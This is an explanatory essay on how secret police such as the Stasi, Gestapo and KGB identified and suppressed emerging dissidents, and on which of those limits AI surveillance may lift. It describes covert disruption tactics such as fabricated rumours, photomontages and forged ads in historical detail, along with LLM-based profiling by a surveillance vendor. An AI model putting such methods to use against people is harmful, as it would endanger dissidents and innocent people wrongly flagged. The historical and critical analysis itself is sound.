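# How regimes have identified emerging dissidents, and what AI changes

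## What early identification involves

Governments that fear losing power often keep a police service to find opponents before they have gathered followers or held a meeting. Familiar examples are the Stasi (the Ministry for State Security, East Germany's secret police from 1950 to 1990) and the Soviet KGB. Such services look for emerging dissidents, people who may come to oppose the government openly but have not yet organised or, in some cases, even spoken out. Once a service has found them, it can warn, isolate or imprison them, and make sure that others hear about it.

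For most of the twentieth century, identifying dissidents early depended on human labour. Officers and informers listened, opened letters and wrote reports, and no service had enough people to watch everybody. AI can now do part of this work. How much that changes depends on which tasks the old services lacked the capacity to do.

### Prevention and reaction

Political scientists distinguish between reactive and preventive repression. Reactive repression comes after dissent has appeared, as when police break up a march or arrest its speakers. Preventive repression aims to stop opposition before it forms. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021), a game-theoretic study of governments and opposition groups, uses the term for any activity by which a government lowers the risk that opponents will threaten its power, including identifying, monitoring and tracking people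 who might become opponents.

*Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) compares preventive and visible repression in two episodes in Zimbabwe. In March 2011 the authorities had indications that the opposition planned a march. They mobilised riot police and arrested organisers, and no march took place. In August 2018, after a disputed election, soldiers fired on crowds and beat protesters, and international media published the pictures. The United States expressed concern about the 2011 arrests but issued new sanctions over the 2018 shootings. Prevention is quieter and easier to deny, so it brings a ruler less punishment from abroad. The paper argues that outside pressure can even push regimes towards prevention, because sanctions punish visible violence more than early arrests.

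Early identification also makes human rights trends harder to interpret. A fall in the number of protesters shot may mean that governments have become gentler or that fewer protests ever start.

### Known and unknown opponents

When police already have a suspect's name, photograph or phone number, they only need to confirm that the person in front of them is that suspect. Finding an opponent whom nobody yet suspects is much harder, because the police must start from the whole population and decide which signs suggest that someone will become a dissident. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call the difference between these tasks one "not of degree but of kind". They accept that AI does the first well but doubt that it can do the second reliably, partly because people who know which signs the police watch for stop showing them.

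Past services often avoided the harder task by waiting for someone else to supply a name. The best-known case is the Gestapo, the secret police of Nazi Germany. The historian Frank McDonough worked through 73,000 surviving files from the Düsseldorf region. Foy (2017), reviewing McDonough's *The Gestapo*, reports that the service never had more than 16,000 full-time officers for 66 million people, or about one for every 4,100. Foy also reports that some 26 percent of its cases began with a denunciation, usually by a neighbour or relative, and that officers released most of the people they investigated. In another review of the book, Gellately concludes that the Gestapo was reactive and depended on prompts from outside. Hitler complained that the country was filling up with denouncers, but the regime decided that too many tips were better than too few.

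### Six steps, each with its own limit

Early identification involves six steps: collecting information, reading it, judging who matters, deciding what to do, acting on the person, and keeping one's own agents obedient. A bottleneck at one step limits how much of this work a security service can do, and easing it helps only until another step becomes the bottleneck. A tool that makes collection almost effortless may therefore change little if nobody has time to read the results.

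Collecting information about people used to take many agents and informers. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what American federal agents would spend on following one person covertly. The standard method places about five agents around the target so that one of them always has a clear path to follow. At $50 an hour each, four weeks of this cost $168,000 on foot and $184,800 by car. A GPS tracker cost about $240, and the phone company Sprint charged police $30 a month for a customer's location. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker, that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Security services that also wanted to know what people said relied on informers. Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024), in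 *Preventing Dissent*, cite figures of 450,000 informers for the Romanian Securitate by 1989 and about 500,000 for the NKVD, a forerunner of the KGB, as early as 1934.

Bankston and Soltani's estimates leave out the cost of having people read reports and connect them. Harrison (2016) recounts in *Fact and Fantasy in Soviet Records* that when Mikhail Gorbachev put Vadim Bakatin in charge of the KGB after the failed coup of August 1991, Bakatin found a daily avalanche of "almost unprocessed" facts on his desk. Bakatin blamed the Communist Party, which had kept analysis for itself and let the KGB only gather facts. The limit on reading was therefore partly about who was allowed to analyse the material, and faster reading alone would not have removed it. Labour was also a limit. Benson and Goldstein (2026) write in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that interpreting location histories, browsing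 records and social ties once took armies of analysts, and even then the results were incomplete.

Judging means picking out, from everyone in the files, the people who may become a threat. It was hard because citizens of a dictatorship have good reason to hide what they think, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. Repression can make this worse. Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1998 that it leaves a ruler less secure by reducing the information available about discontent, an idea known as the dictator's dilemma. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) re-examines that idea skeptically. The police also distorted the judgments themselves. According to Harrison, Stalin required investigators to presume that anyone could be an enemy, and that gaps in the evidence might only mean the enemy had covered their tracks.

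An official with the authority to choose had to spend time deciding whether to leave a suspect alone, watch them longer, warn them or arrest them. The decision also carried risk, since arresting a harmless person makes enemies of that person's friends. Stalin's successors sharply raised the burden of proof. Suspicion still led to an investigation, but an arrest now required independent facts pointing to guilt. Automation can leave these limits of time and risk in place or even tighten them. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that a regime magnifies every error if it lets software act alone, but alerts soon pile up if analysts must check each one.

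Acting against a suspected dissident once required officers, interrogation rooms and cells, and 16,000 Gestapo men could visit only a limited number of people. Some actions now need very few staff. In 2022, during a banking scandal in China's Henan province, local officials reportedly kept depositors from travelling to a protest by remotely turning their covid health codes red. Stopping them would once have required police at the railway stations.

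Rulers also have to keep their own police obedient. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) distinguish two ways a security service can serve itself. It can use its position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense, or it can take bribes and other private profits. Agents may also refuse orders. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocrats have always needed humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be.

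The limits are connected. According to Harrison, Stalin kept his force of investigators modest in size, split it into smaller agencies as it grew, and barred it from analysing policy so that it could not become a rival centre of power. Fear of the police was therefore one reason to have fewer of them, which left less capacity for reading and for acting. A ruler who could replace officers with software might escape that trade-off, so obedience belongs on the list with the more obvious limits.

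### Deterrence by example

A service that can act on only a few people has reason to use deterrence by example, which means punishing or exposing those few so that many others hold back. Its effect depends on how likely the others think they are to be detected. Choulis and colleagues treat secret police as reducing protest in two ways, through this fear of detection and through the intelligence they gather.

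The method can backfire. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, summarise research by Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel on well-known online activists whom Saudi Arabia imprisoned or tortured. The activists were less likely to keep criticising the government after their release, but their followers became more hostile to it, and Google searches for the activists' names rose.

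A regime's reputation for seeing everything can spread fear more widely than arrests do. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time. Citizens who believe an algorithm may be reading their messages censor themselves, whether or not one is. The bluff works only while people believe it, and Anastasopoulos and Lian expect fear to turn quickly into anger once a system fails in public.

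### How to count mistakes

Five terms from statistics describe how well a search for hidden opponents works. Suppose that police in a town screen 1,000 adults, ten of whom would go on to organise against the government. The base rate, the share of a population that has the trait the police are looking for, is 1 percent. The police flag 40 people, including eight of the ten future organisers.

| Term | Meaning | In the town |
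|---|---|---|
| False positive | A person whom the police flag wrongly | A piano teacher who visits a dissident's flat to give lessons, one of 32 such people |
| False negative | A person whom the police should have flagged and missed | A quiet engineer who never talks politics, one of two |
| Precision | The share of flagged people whom the police were right to flag | 8 of 40, or 20 percent |
| Recall | The share of the people sought whom the police flagged | 8 of 10, or 80 percent |

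There is usually a trade-off between precision and recall. If the police lower their threshold for suspicion and flag 200 people, they may catch all ten organisers, but precision drops to 5 percent and 190 harmless people come under investigation. The base rate matters as much as the quality of the method. Where real opponents are very rare, even a highly accurate system flags far more innocent people than opponents.

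Terms like "false positive" come from fields in which somebody eventually learns the right answer, as when a doctor follows up a test with a biopsy. Police who intervene early prevent this kind of check. If they frighten a woman into silence at 22, nobody can learn what she would have done at 25. Not all rulers count a false positive as a failure, either. Soviet investigators fabricated charges on a large scale during the Great Terror of the 1930s, and some wrongful arrests may be useful to a regime that wants everyone to feel at risk.

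### What kinds of evidence exist

Police archives give the closest view of the work. Balcells and Sullivan (2018), in *Seeing Like Combatants*, point out that security force files often cover events more fully than newspapers or outside monitors could, and let researchers see how an organisation reported internally. They warn that such files are a convenience sample, limited to events that the state noticed and recorded. Dissidents who escaped attention left no file, so archives are poor evidence of how many the police missed. Officers may also have recorded things that were untrue. Harrison thinks that historians can correct for much of this, because Soviet investigators could invent only within limits that the leadership set, and a reader who knows what the leaders believed in a given year can tell where to expect inventions. The files are therefore more trustworthy on procedure and workload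 than on whether a suspect was really an opponent.

Statistical studies cover many countries but have to measure prevention by proxy, because no one observes it directly. Choulis and colleagues recorded whether a secret police organisation existed in each of 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010, and compared this with a protest score that combines eight datasets. Their yes-or-no variable does not distinguish small services from large ones. Andirin and colleagues used security alerts that the risk-management firm Crisis24 sends to its clients. They reasoned that a regime which blocks every protest it sees coming will face only protests it did not foresee, so they counted a month in which the alerts gave no advance notice of a protest as a sign of prevention. A month in which nobody wanted to protest would look the same, a problem they acknowledge and test for.

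Systems now in use are mostly secret, and what the public knows about them comes largely from leaks, court cases and vendors' own claims. Benson and Goldstein analysed internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet censorship and monitoring technology. The minutes and progress reports describe research on using large language models (AI systems trained on text that can read, write and classify it) to combine people's movements, contacts and browsing into profiles and to anticipate what "harmful" individuals might do next. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted, but Benson and Goldstein say that its present capabilities remain unclear and that the predictions may be weaker than the designers hope. Vendors' claims deserve even more doubt, because a firm selling surveillance software gains by overstating its reliability.

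### Which limits AI lifts

Few people dispute that software has made it easier to collect information about citizens, or that it is making that information easier to read. The sharpest disagreement is over judging who opposes the regime. *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, a study of digital surveillance in dictatorships, argues that such surveillance solves the ruler's problem of not knowing what individual citizens really think, and so lets the state aim repression at radical opponents. Amodei goes further and finds it plausible that a sufficiently powerful AI could list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who never say so. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the old knowledge problem is "not solved by AI but only masked", because the data still come from frightened citizens and from officials with careers to protect.

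If AI identifies emerging dissidents accurately, they lose the protection of being unknown. If it judges badly and the police act on it anyway, the harm falls on people who were never opponents, and Benson and Goldstein expect even imperfect systems to widen repression in this way. Amodei thinks citizens of democracies are also at risk, because the safeguards against turning the security services inward rely partly on the number of people who would have to cooperate, and AI tools need very few. The question is therefore which of the six limits AI lifts, and who is exposed as a result.

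## The Stasi: from first suspicion to covert disruption

The Stasi was far larger than the Gestapo. In October 1989 it employed about 91,000 people full-time in a country of about 16.4 million, or one for every 180 inhabitants, compared with one Gestapo officer for about every 4,100. The Stasi also left behind the written rules its officers used to choose whom to watch and what to do about them. The most important is Directive 1/76, on the handling of secret investigations, which Erich Mielke, Minister for State Security from 1957 to 1989, issued in January 1976.

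### "Who is who?"

The process started with a question Stasi officers called "Wer ist wer?" ("Who is who?"). Mielke expected them to know where the people in their area of responsibility stood politically and what they might do. In *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of “Operational Cases”*, Mielke (1976) told the heads of Stasi units that casework should above all "preemptively prohibit hostile-negative forces from having an effect". "Hostile-negative" was the Stasi's usual label for opponents, and it covered attitudes as well as acts.

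The Stasi could not examine 16 million people with equal care, so each unit chose focal areas, such as a factory, a region or a circle of people that seemed especially important or exposed to hostile influence. Officers then recruited informers in or near those areas, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the German Federal Archives' online collection of Stasi documents with commentary. Most informers cooperated out of conviction, few for money and even fewer because of blackmail. On average, they stayed for six to ten years or longer.

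Directive 1/76 lists what informers had to find out about a person who had drawn attention. Some items are close to ordinary police work, such as breaches of the law or repeated appearances near military sites. Others concern opinions, including remarks that pointed to a hostile attitude and the spreading of "revisionist" theories. Officers also wanted to know about the person's contacts with West Germans and West Berliners, behaviour during political high points and periods of tension, strength of character, and the influence of friends.

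One item on the list is contradictory behaviour at work, at home and in leisure time, and its causes. Looking for contradictions was a way to get past preference falsification, because people who hid their views from a manager might not hide them from a friend. Mielke therefore told officers to use informers mainly to build confidential relationships with suspects. These relationships could reveal opinions that no public record contained, but a friendship takes months to build and an informer can keep up only a few.

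Most of the other signs were weak. A very large number of East Germans had relatives or friends in the West, and hardly any of them would ever organise against the government. In the terms of the screening example, treating Western contacts as a warning sign would have given high recall but very low precision.

### Comparing each report with the files

After every meeting with an informer, the officer had to check whether the Stasi already had information on the person or matter reported. Under the rules in the Stasi-Mediathek, the officer looked first in two card indexes that the unit kept itself, then, if necessary, in the central records of the ministry and those of other state bodies. The officer decided only after these checks whether to open a case, take some preventive step or inform the party leadership.

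One of the two indexes, which the Stasi introduced in 1974 and called the VSH index, listed people it knew very little about. They were not important enough for a card in the main working index, and no officer was actively investigating them. A stray remark could stay on file there for years until a second report drew attention to it. In 1980 Mielke made the index compulsory for all operational units and widened the range of people it had to cover.

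The other index used edge-notched cards. Each card had a row of holes along its edge, each standing for a characteristic. To find everyone with a given characteristic, a clerk pushed a needle through that hole in the whole deck and lifted the needle, and the cards notched at that position fell out.

Specialised analysts worked with these records. The Stasi-Mediathek describes them as mostly officers with field experience. Directive 1/76 required them to constantly compare all new information with the unit's existing records, looking especially for elements of a criminal offence, connections between people and personal details. They also had to record everything and hand promising material to the head of the unit with concrete proposals.

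The reading step was at its most laborious here. Looking up a name was quick, but finding an unexpected link between two reports was harder, because the needle could find only characteristics that somebody had thought to code. Everything else depended on an analyst's memory. Software that searches and interprets free text is not limited to coded characteristics.

In the 1970s the department that secretly opened mail introduced machines for opening and resealing letters, along with X-ray equipment. Its staff nevertheless grew by 41.5 percent between 1979 and 1983, according to the commentary in the Stasi-Mediathek. The machines may not have caused the growth, but they clearly did not remove the need for people to judge whether a letter mattered.

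### The OPK and the OV

When the first indications seemed worth following up, officers could open an OPK (*Operative Personenkontrolle*, or operational person check). The Stasi introduced this procedure in 1971 to test suspicions before committing to a full investigation. Officers gathered information from employers, the police, other state bodies and informers, and used covert methods such as surveillance if they thought it necessary. Every OPK ended with a report.

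The Stasi also opened OPKs on people it did not see as opponents. The ministry's early instructions, MfS (1971), provided for checks on people in important positions whom Western services might approach, and required officers to use the results to choose candidates for recruitment as informers. A check based on a mistaken suspicion could therefore still be useful to the Stasi if it identified a loyal and well-connected citizen who might become an informer.

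Mielke tried to limit the number of checks. Directive 1/76 allowed OPKs meant to lead to an investigation only when there were actual indications of a person's hostile activity. It also told officers to take preventive measures while the check was still running, so a person could feel the consequences before anyone had confirmed the suspicion.

If the suspicion grew stronger, the unit opened an OV (*Operativer Vorgang*, or operational case), a full secret investigation of a person or group. It usually began with signs of what the Stasi regarded as a crime, often a breach of political rules. When anonymous leaflets or letters appeared, officers opened an OV against persons unknown and worked through the people they considered likely authors.

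Officers on an OV could have a suspect followed, secretly search the flat, intercept mail, tap the telephone and get help from the police, customs or the suspect's employer. They also investigated family, friends and colleagues. Directive 1/76 told them to weigh the effort against the expected results, so even the Stasi had to ration these methods.

Each OV had a written plan of measures. In a case code-named "Bekenntnis" ("Confession"), the opening report dates from June 1984 and the plan for covert disruption from October 1985, 16 months later. The Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv, which holds the Stasi's files, has published documents on the case for schools.

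The main ways officers could end an OV were to start criminal proceedings, recruit the suspect, use Zersetzung (covert disruption, literally "decomposition") or close the case because they had not confirmed the suspicion. Criminal proceedings were often against people who wanted to leave the country rather than change it. Under Erich Honecker, who led the ruling Socialist Unity Party from 1971 to 1989, about half of all Stasi criminal investigations concerned illegal border crossing.

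### Why the Stasi turned to Zersetzung

In its first decades the Stasi arrested opponents quickly and harshly. It later turned to covert methods, and LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), an account by Brandenburg's state commissioner for the legacy of the communist dictatorship, attributes the change to East Germany's new position abroad. After the 1972 treaty with West Germany, many countries established diplomatic relations with East Germany, and it joined the United Nations. It also committed itself to human rights by signing the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Embassies and foreign press offices opened in East Berlin. The government still meant to suppress its opponents, but it wanted to do so less visibly. Andirin and colleagues describe the same incentive in Zimbabwe.

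At a seminar for senior officers, Mielke (1975) recommended covert measures against opponents whom the state, for political reasons, did not want to prosecute. He meant these measures mainly for hostile groups that the Stasi had already identified. He also wanted officers to use them more often on gatherings of young people and artists whom he described as "negative", unstable and easily influenced, to split up the gatherings in time and steer the participants in a "progressive" direction.

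Directive 1/76 turned this into a standard procedure. Its section on Zersetzung defines the aim as splitting, paralysing, disorganising and isolating "hostile-negative forces" by creating or deepening conflicts between them. Officers were to use it especially in the following situations:

- They had proof of a crime, but a trial was undesirable for political reasons.
- A prosecution was under way, and they also wanted to break up the group around the accused or limit its influence on the public.
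- They wanted to prevent hostile activity, for example by stopping a group before it had any effect.
- People or organisations were spreading ideas that the Stasi considered subversive.

In the first situation, the Stasi had enough evidence to prosecute but avoided a trial because of how it would look. The third and fourth situations did not require a crime. Zersetzung was therefore partly a substitute for prison and partly a way to act on suspicions that could not have led to prison, even under East German law.

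The directive lists forms of Zersetzung that the Stasi considered proven. One was to ruin a person's reputation by mixing verifiable, discrediting facts with false claims that were believable and impossible to refute. Another was to arrange failures at work and in social life until the person lost confidence. Within groups, officers stirred up envy and mutual suspicion. They also had other authorities call members up for military service, ban them from their professions or expel them from the country.

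Because Zersetzung was secret, it deterred other people much less than a trial would have. People who heard about an arrest could take it as a warning, but they had no reason to see one in a broken marriage or a lost job if they did not know the Stasi had caused it.

Covert disruption was also slow to approve and hard to plan. The head of a main department or a Stasi district administration had to confirm every plan, and Mielke or a deputy had to confirm plans against organisations, groups or prominent people. A major general approved a January 1978 plan against the dissident chemist Robert Havemann, which the Stasi-Mediathek reproduces.

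The Stasi trained officers for this work at its own university in Potsdam, which taught "operational psychology". In a diploma thesis there on measures against people in the arts, Captain Joachim Tischendorf called a thorough analysis of the case file the most important basis for any plan. In another thesis, Pechmann (1986) told colleagues that there was no recipe for such measures, because each depended on the available material, the circumstances and the target's character.

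### A pastor in Pankow

In 1981 a peace circle formed in a Protestant parish in Pankow, a district of East Berlin. Its members worked in small groups on different topics. The Stasi placed informers among them and investigated the circle as OV "Virus". In August 1983 officers wrote a Zersetzung (covert disruption) plan, which the Stasi-Mediathek has published.

The circle was vulnerable because it met in the church and needed the parish's consent to continue, so the officers targeted the pastor, who was active in the circle. According to LAkD, the Stasi first tried to start a rumour that she was having an affair by circulating photomontages in the parish and the circle that showed her partner as a deceived husband. This unsettled the parish, and after four weeks the pastor reported the pictures to the police.

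The Stasi also exploited her complaint, instructing the police to summon her acquaintances, relatives and even strangers for questioning, so that the inquiry spread the rumour to people who had never seen the pictures. When she tried to withdraw the complaint, the police refused. They closed the investigation months later without a result.

Meanwhile the Stasi sent large numbers of its own people to every public event the circle held, where they spoke up, steered the discussion and stifled it. The officers cared less about winning the arguments than about making the evenings dull for people who wanted open conversation, so that the circle would not attract visitors from other parts of the country.

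The operation required informers who knew how the parish worked, someone to make the pictures and distribute them unnoticed, police officers to conduct pointless interviews, and staff to fill a church hall repeatedly. Without the informers' detailed knowledge, the Stasi could not have realised that the parish's consent mattered or that a rumour about a marriage would threaten it. The operation was designed for one small group, and little of it would have worked on another.

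The Stasi succeeded in the short term, and the circle broke up. Its most active members turned up in other opposition movements in the autumn of 1989.

Some measures took less labour. In November 1976 the Stasi arrested several people in Jena in an OV called "Pegasus" but deliberately left one member of the circle, Siegfried Reiprich, free. Interrogators told the prisoners or hinted to them that he had testified against them. After the Stasi deported them to the West, some voiced their suspicion in public, and the rumour ended completely only when the files were opened after 1989. Leaving Reiprich free took almost no work, but the tactic succeeded only because officers already had his friends in custody.

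Covert disruption depended on secrecy, as the case of the civil rights activist Wolfgang Templin shows. Strangers, many of them furious, began to arrive at Templin's door because someone had answered their small ads in his name and promised excellent deals. He collected the forged postcards and showed them to later visitors to calm them. After weeks of this, he received notice of a delivery of live chicks, and detectives came to investigate the scale of his business. Templin then made the story public, the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported it, and the Stasi stopped.

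Nobody knows how many people suffered such treatment. In 2007 Saxony's commissioner for the Stasi files estimated that about 5,000 had suffered lasting harm. Economists have since found that the informer network also did wider damage by lowering trust.

### How many people the system needed

The table gives the size of the main groups behind this work in the late 1980s. The figures for observation staff and the other groups below the first row come from the Stasi-Mediathek.

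| Group | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff, all departments | about 91,000 | October 1989 |
| Officers who ran informers | 12,000 to 13,000 | final years |
| Observation departments | 4,469 | end of 1988 |
| Officers who checked mail | 2,192 | October 1989 |
| Criminal investigators and their staff | 1,225 | end of 1988 |
| Informers, by the archive's count | about 189,000 | 1989 |
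| Informers with direct access to suspected enemies | about 3,900 | December 1988 |

The number of informers is disputed, mostly because of disagreement over who counts as one. The archive counts 189,000, or one for every 89 inhabitants, while the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued in *Stasi konkret* (2013) that about 109,000 is nearer the truth. Some 173,000 of the archive's 189,000 worked for the Stasi's domestic units. Those 173,000 include 33,000 "social collaborators for security", openly loyal citizens whom the Stasi did not normally use against suspects, and roughly 30,000 people who mainly lent a flat, an address or a telephone for secret meetings. Without these two groups, about 110,000 remain.

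The last row of the table matters more for early identification than either total. Only about 3,900 informers were in the category that had contact with suspected enemies or worked on them directly. The Stasi could hear what people said in almost any workplace, but it had few sources close to the people it most wanted to understand.

The officers who ran the informers were also stretched. With 173,000 domestic informers and 12,000 to 13,000 officers, each officer had about 14 informers on average. An officer who met each informer every three weeks would have had a meeting nearly every working day, and a report to write and compare with the files for each one. The same officers handled the OPKs and OVs. In the late 1980s the Stasi had several thousand OVs open at a time and a larger number of OPKs.

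Physical surveillance was even scarcer. Bankston and Soltani describe an American standard of five agents at a time to follow one person, so following someone around the clock takes about 21 people working forty-hour weeks. At that rate, the 4,469 members of the observation departments could have followed about 210 people if they had done nothing else. The real number was presumably lower, since these departments also carried out other inquiries.

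### What the Stasi knew in 1989

At the end of 1988 the Stasi's leadership ordered its district administrations to report on political opposition in their areas. The results were ready in May 1989. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi counted about 160 groups with some 2,500 people, almost entirely within the structures of the Protestant churches. About 600 of these people played leading roles, and about 60 formed a "hard core".

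This was good as a list of organisers. Informers belonged to many of the groups and helped found new ones. Wolfgang Schnur, who became chairman of the new party Democratic Awakening, was a long-standing informer, and so was Ibrahim Böhme, a founder of East Germany's new Social Democratic Party. By the end of 1988 the Stasi had also listed about 86,000 people for special measures in a crisis, including nearly 3,000 for arrest and more than 10,000 for isolation camps. The leadership never carried out these plans.

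In 1989, opposition soon spread beyond the groups on the list. In May, activists who watched the count at the local elections showed that the government had falsified the result. In September, Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria, and tens of thousands left. Those who stayed saw colleagues and relatives leave, and many began to demand change at home. New Forum, a citizens' movement founded that month, quickly attracted signatures from people with no history of opposition.

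Mielke worried about a repeat of the uprising of 17 June 1953. On 31 August 1989 he asked his district commanders whether another was about to break out. A colonel assured him that it was not, because the Stasi was there to prevent it.

In a 1991 article, Timur Kuran explained why such revolutions surprise everyone. People who privately dislike a government may each be willing to protest only once a certain number of others are protesting. A small event can then bring out the first few, whose presence brings out more. No informer could have reported that these people were about to protest, because the people themselves did not know it. The Stasi had looked for individuals with hostile intentions, but turnout came to depend on what ordinary citizens thought their neighbours would do.

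Better knowledge of the organisers would have changed little by then. Earlier arrests might have made more difference, but the Stasi had adopted Zersetzung because arrests were politically damaging. The government also had few ideas about how to respond to accurate reports. During 1989 Stasi officers told the party in some detail about shortages and discontent, but the party leaders, whose policies had caused these problems, did not change course.

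### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

For years people had met on Monday evenings in Leipzig's Nikolai Church to pray for peace. In September 1989 the meetings began to turn into demonstrations, and on 2 October perhaps 20,000 people marched. Police broke up that march with force, and did the same to protests in several cities on 7 October, East Germany's fortieth anniversary. On 8 October Honecker instructed the party's district leaders to stop further "riots" from the outset.

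The authorities prepared for a confrontation on Monday, 9 October, by assembling around 8,000 police, soldiers and workers' militia members. A militia commander had written in the local newspaper that his men would defend socialism with weapons if necessary. That afternoon, some 600 party members took seats in the Nikolai Church, much as Stasi staff had once filled the hall in Pankow.

About 70,000 people marched that evening. Even if all 2,500 people in the Stasi's survey had come to Leipzig, they would have made up less than 4 percent of the crowd.

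Helmut Hackenberg, acting party chief of the Leipzig district, had to decide what to do. He telephoned Egon Krenz, the member of the party leadership responsible for security, who said he would call back. At around half past six, still without an answer, Hackenberg ordered the forces to pull back and act only in self-defence. Krenz called back to approve the order about three-quarters of an hour later, after the marchers had passed the points where the police might have stopped them.

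Historians weigh the reasons differently. Many consider the size of the crowd decisive because it made the plan to block the march and arrest its leaders unworkable. The marchers also stayed peaceful and gave the police no pretext. Six prominent citizens, among them the conductor Kurt Masur and three local party secretaries, had called for calm and dialogue in a statement broadcast over loudspeakers in the city centre. Commanders also doubted their own forces, since some militia members had not reported for duty and conscripts feared meeting friends or relatives in the crowd. The Soviet army, which had crushed the uprising of 1953, stayed in its barracks. Krenz later claimed credit for the outcome, but the timing of his call counts against this.

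No written order to shoot has been found. Honecker had demanded an end to the demonstrations but left local officials to decide how, and on the night none of them was willing to take responsibility for a massacre. Leipzig is therefore strong evidence for Amodei's view that autocrats depend on people who may refuse, although Hackenberg seems to have been influenced as much by the size of the crowd as by conscience.

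Honecker resigned nine days later. On 4 December citizens in Erfurt, alarmed by signs that officers were burning files, occupied the Stasi's district headquarters. People in Leipzig and other cities did the same that day. The occupiers saved much of the Stasi's paper records.

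## Other archives: the KGB, the FBI and Ba'athist Iraq

Few secret police services have lost control of their records as completely as the Stasi did. The KGB's central archive in Moscow is still closed, but Lithuania opened the files of the KGB's Lithuanian branch after independence. In the United States, burglars and later a Senate committee exposed the FBI's operations against domestic opponents. The records of Iraq's Ba'ath Party left the country after Saddam Hussein's government fell in 2003. All three organisations had more possible opponents than they could deal with individually, and each saved effort in a different way.

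### A talk instead of a trial

The KGB relied on profilaktika, which meant summoning people for a warning talk instead of prosecuting them. The word is a medical term for disease prevention. Stalin's police had imprisoned or killed people they regarded as potential enemies. In June 1958, five years after Stalin's death, the Soviet Supreme Court found that too many political prosecutions lacked evidence of hostile intent. Early in 1959 the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that preventive talks would become central to the civic education of young people.

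In *If You Do Not Change Your Behaviour*, Harrison (2015) compares the way KGB officers sorted people to medical triage. Officers ignored citizens who behaved well and punished repeat offenders and people who openly rejected the Soviet system. They gave a warning talk to first-time offenders who still professed loyalty. Harrison infers this scheme from training materials, and no KGB document sets it out in exactly these terms. A rule like this made the decision easier, because officers only had to see how a person responded to a warning and did not have to predict what that person would become.

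*You Have Been Warned* (Harrison, 2010) follows one case from beginning to end. Algirdas Aulas, aged 34, headed a section in an electronics design bureau in Vilnius and had access to top secret documents. An informer reported that he told anti-Soviet jokes and kept praising the American way of life. The KGB set other informers on him, and they confirmed the report. It then collected formal statements from his past and present colleagues, so that it could confront him without revealing who had informed.

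On 18 October 1978 three officers interviewed Aulas. He denied everything until they cited specific remarks he had made. He then admitted repeating jokes but said he had no hostile intentions, blamed his inexperience as a manager, and promised to change. The officers informed the party committees at his workplace and in his neighbourhood. They recommended no further surveillance, but their superior overruled them and ordered a year of it.

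According to Harrison, people summoned by the KGB usually denied the allegations and then gave way, and some thanked the officers for their advice. The detailed evidence showed them that someone close to them was an informer, so the talk damaged their trust in friends and colleagues as well as frightening them. Zersetzung, the Stasi's covert disruption, had a similar effect on trust, but its victims often did not know who was behind their troubles, while people summoned by the KGB knew exactly what to stop doing.

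Historians disagree about whether the KGB wanted to change people's minds or only their behaviour. Harrison has argued that the talks worked through fear. Cohn (2017), in *Coercion, Reeducation, and the Prophylactic Chat*, describes a mixture of ordinary police coercion and sincere attempts at moral reform. This mixture outlived the enthusiasm of the Khrushchev years because it suited the KGB. In 1963, for example, the Lithuanian KGB assigned two agents to talk a young poet out of her religious and pessimistic views, and later reported that she was editing her factory's wall newspaper.

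### Whom the KGB summoned

*If You Do Not Change Your Behavior* (Nazrullaeva and Harrison, 2024) uses reports on 790 people in Lithuania whom the KGB warned in the late 1950s and the 1970s. Most were young men of ordinary background, and few were intellectuals. In the 1950s many were still at school or college. One group ranged in age from seven to 14. The average age of those over 14 was about 27 in the 1950s and 33 in the 1970s.

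Their offences were mostly small. Some had got drunk and talked too much, or passed on what they had heard on foreign radio. Others had painted slogans, distributed leaflets or met foreign sailors in the port of Klaipėda. The KGB treated such behaviour as contagious. In reports from the 1970s, its officers wrote more about "unhealthy" remarks and their effect on people around the speaker, and less about re-educating the speaker.

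Nazrullaeva and Harrison distinguish between known and unknown risks. Known risks were people who already had a card in the KGB's files because of their past, such as former landowners or prisoners returning from the camps. They were a minority of those warned even in the 1950s, and their share then fell. Party members were overrepresented among those warned. By the 1970s, therefore, the KGB could not have used its records to identify in advance most of the people it warned. It found them because somebody heard what they said, or because officers intercepted a letter or a telephone call.

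### Twenty-four warnings for every prosecution

In October 1975 the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, sent the party's Central Committee a secret report on the results. The table uses his figures, which Harrison reproduces. The ratios in the last two rows are calculated from them.

| Soviet Union | 1967–70 | 1971–74 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutions for state crimes | 2,456 | 2,423 |
| Prosecutions for anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda alone | 381 | 348 |
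| Preventive warnings | 58,298 | 63,108 |
| Warnings for anti-Soviet activity alone | 35,316 | 34,700 |
| Warned people who later stood trial | 100 | 50 |
| Warnings per prosecution | 24 | 26 |
| Warnings per prosecution, anti-Soviet activity only | 93 | 100 |

The overall ratio understates how much the KGB relied on talks rather than prosecutions to deal with political dissent, because "state crimes" also included smuggling, currency offences and illegal border crossing. For anti-Soviet activity alone, the KGB issued almost a hundred warnings for every prosecution.

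The KGB saved effort by prosecuting a few people as an example and warning many more. A prosecution required a trial, a prison place and evidence that a court would accept, which informers' reports usually were not. A warning talk could rely on those reports and left the person at work. But the talks were frightening only because everyone knew that the KGB could also send people to prison. A few hundred political prosecutions over four years were enough to make more than 30,000 warnings credible.

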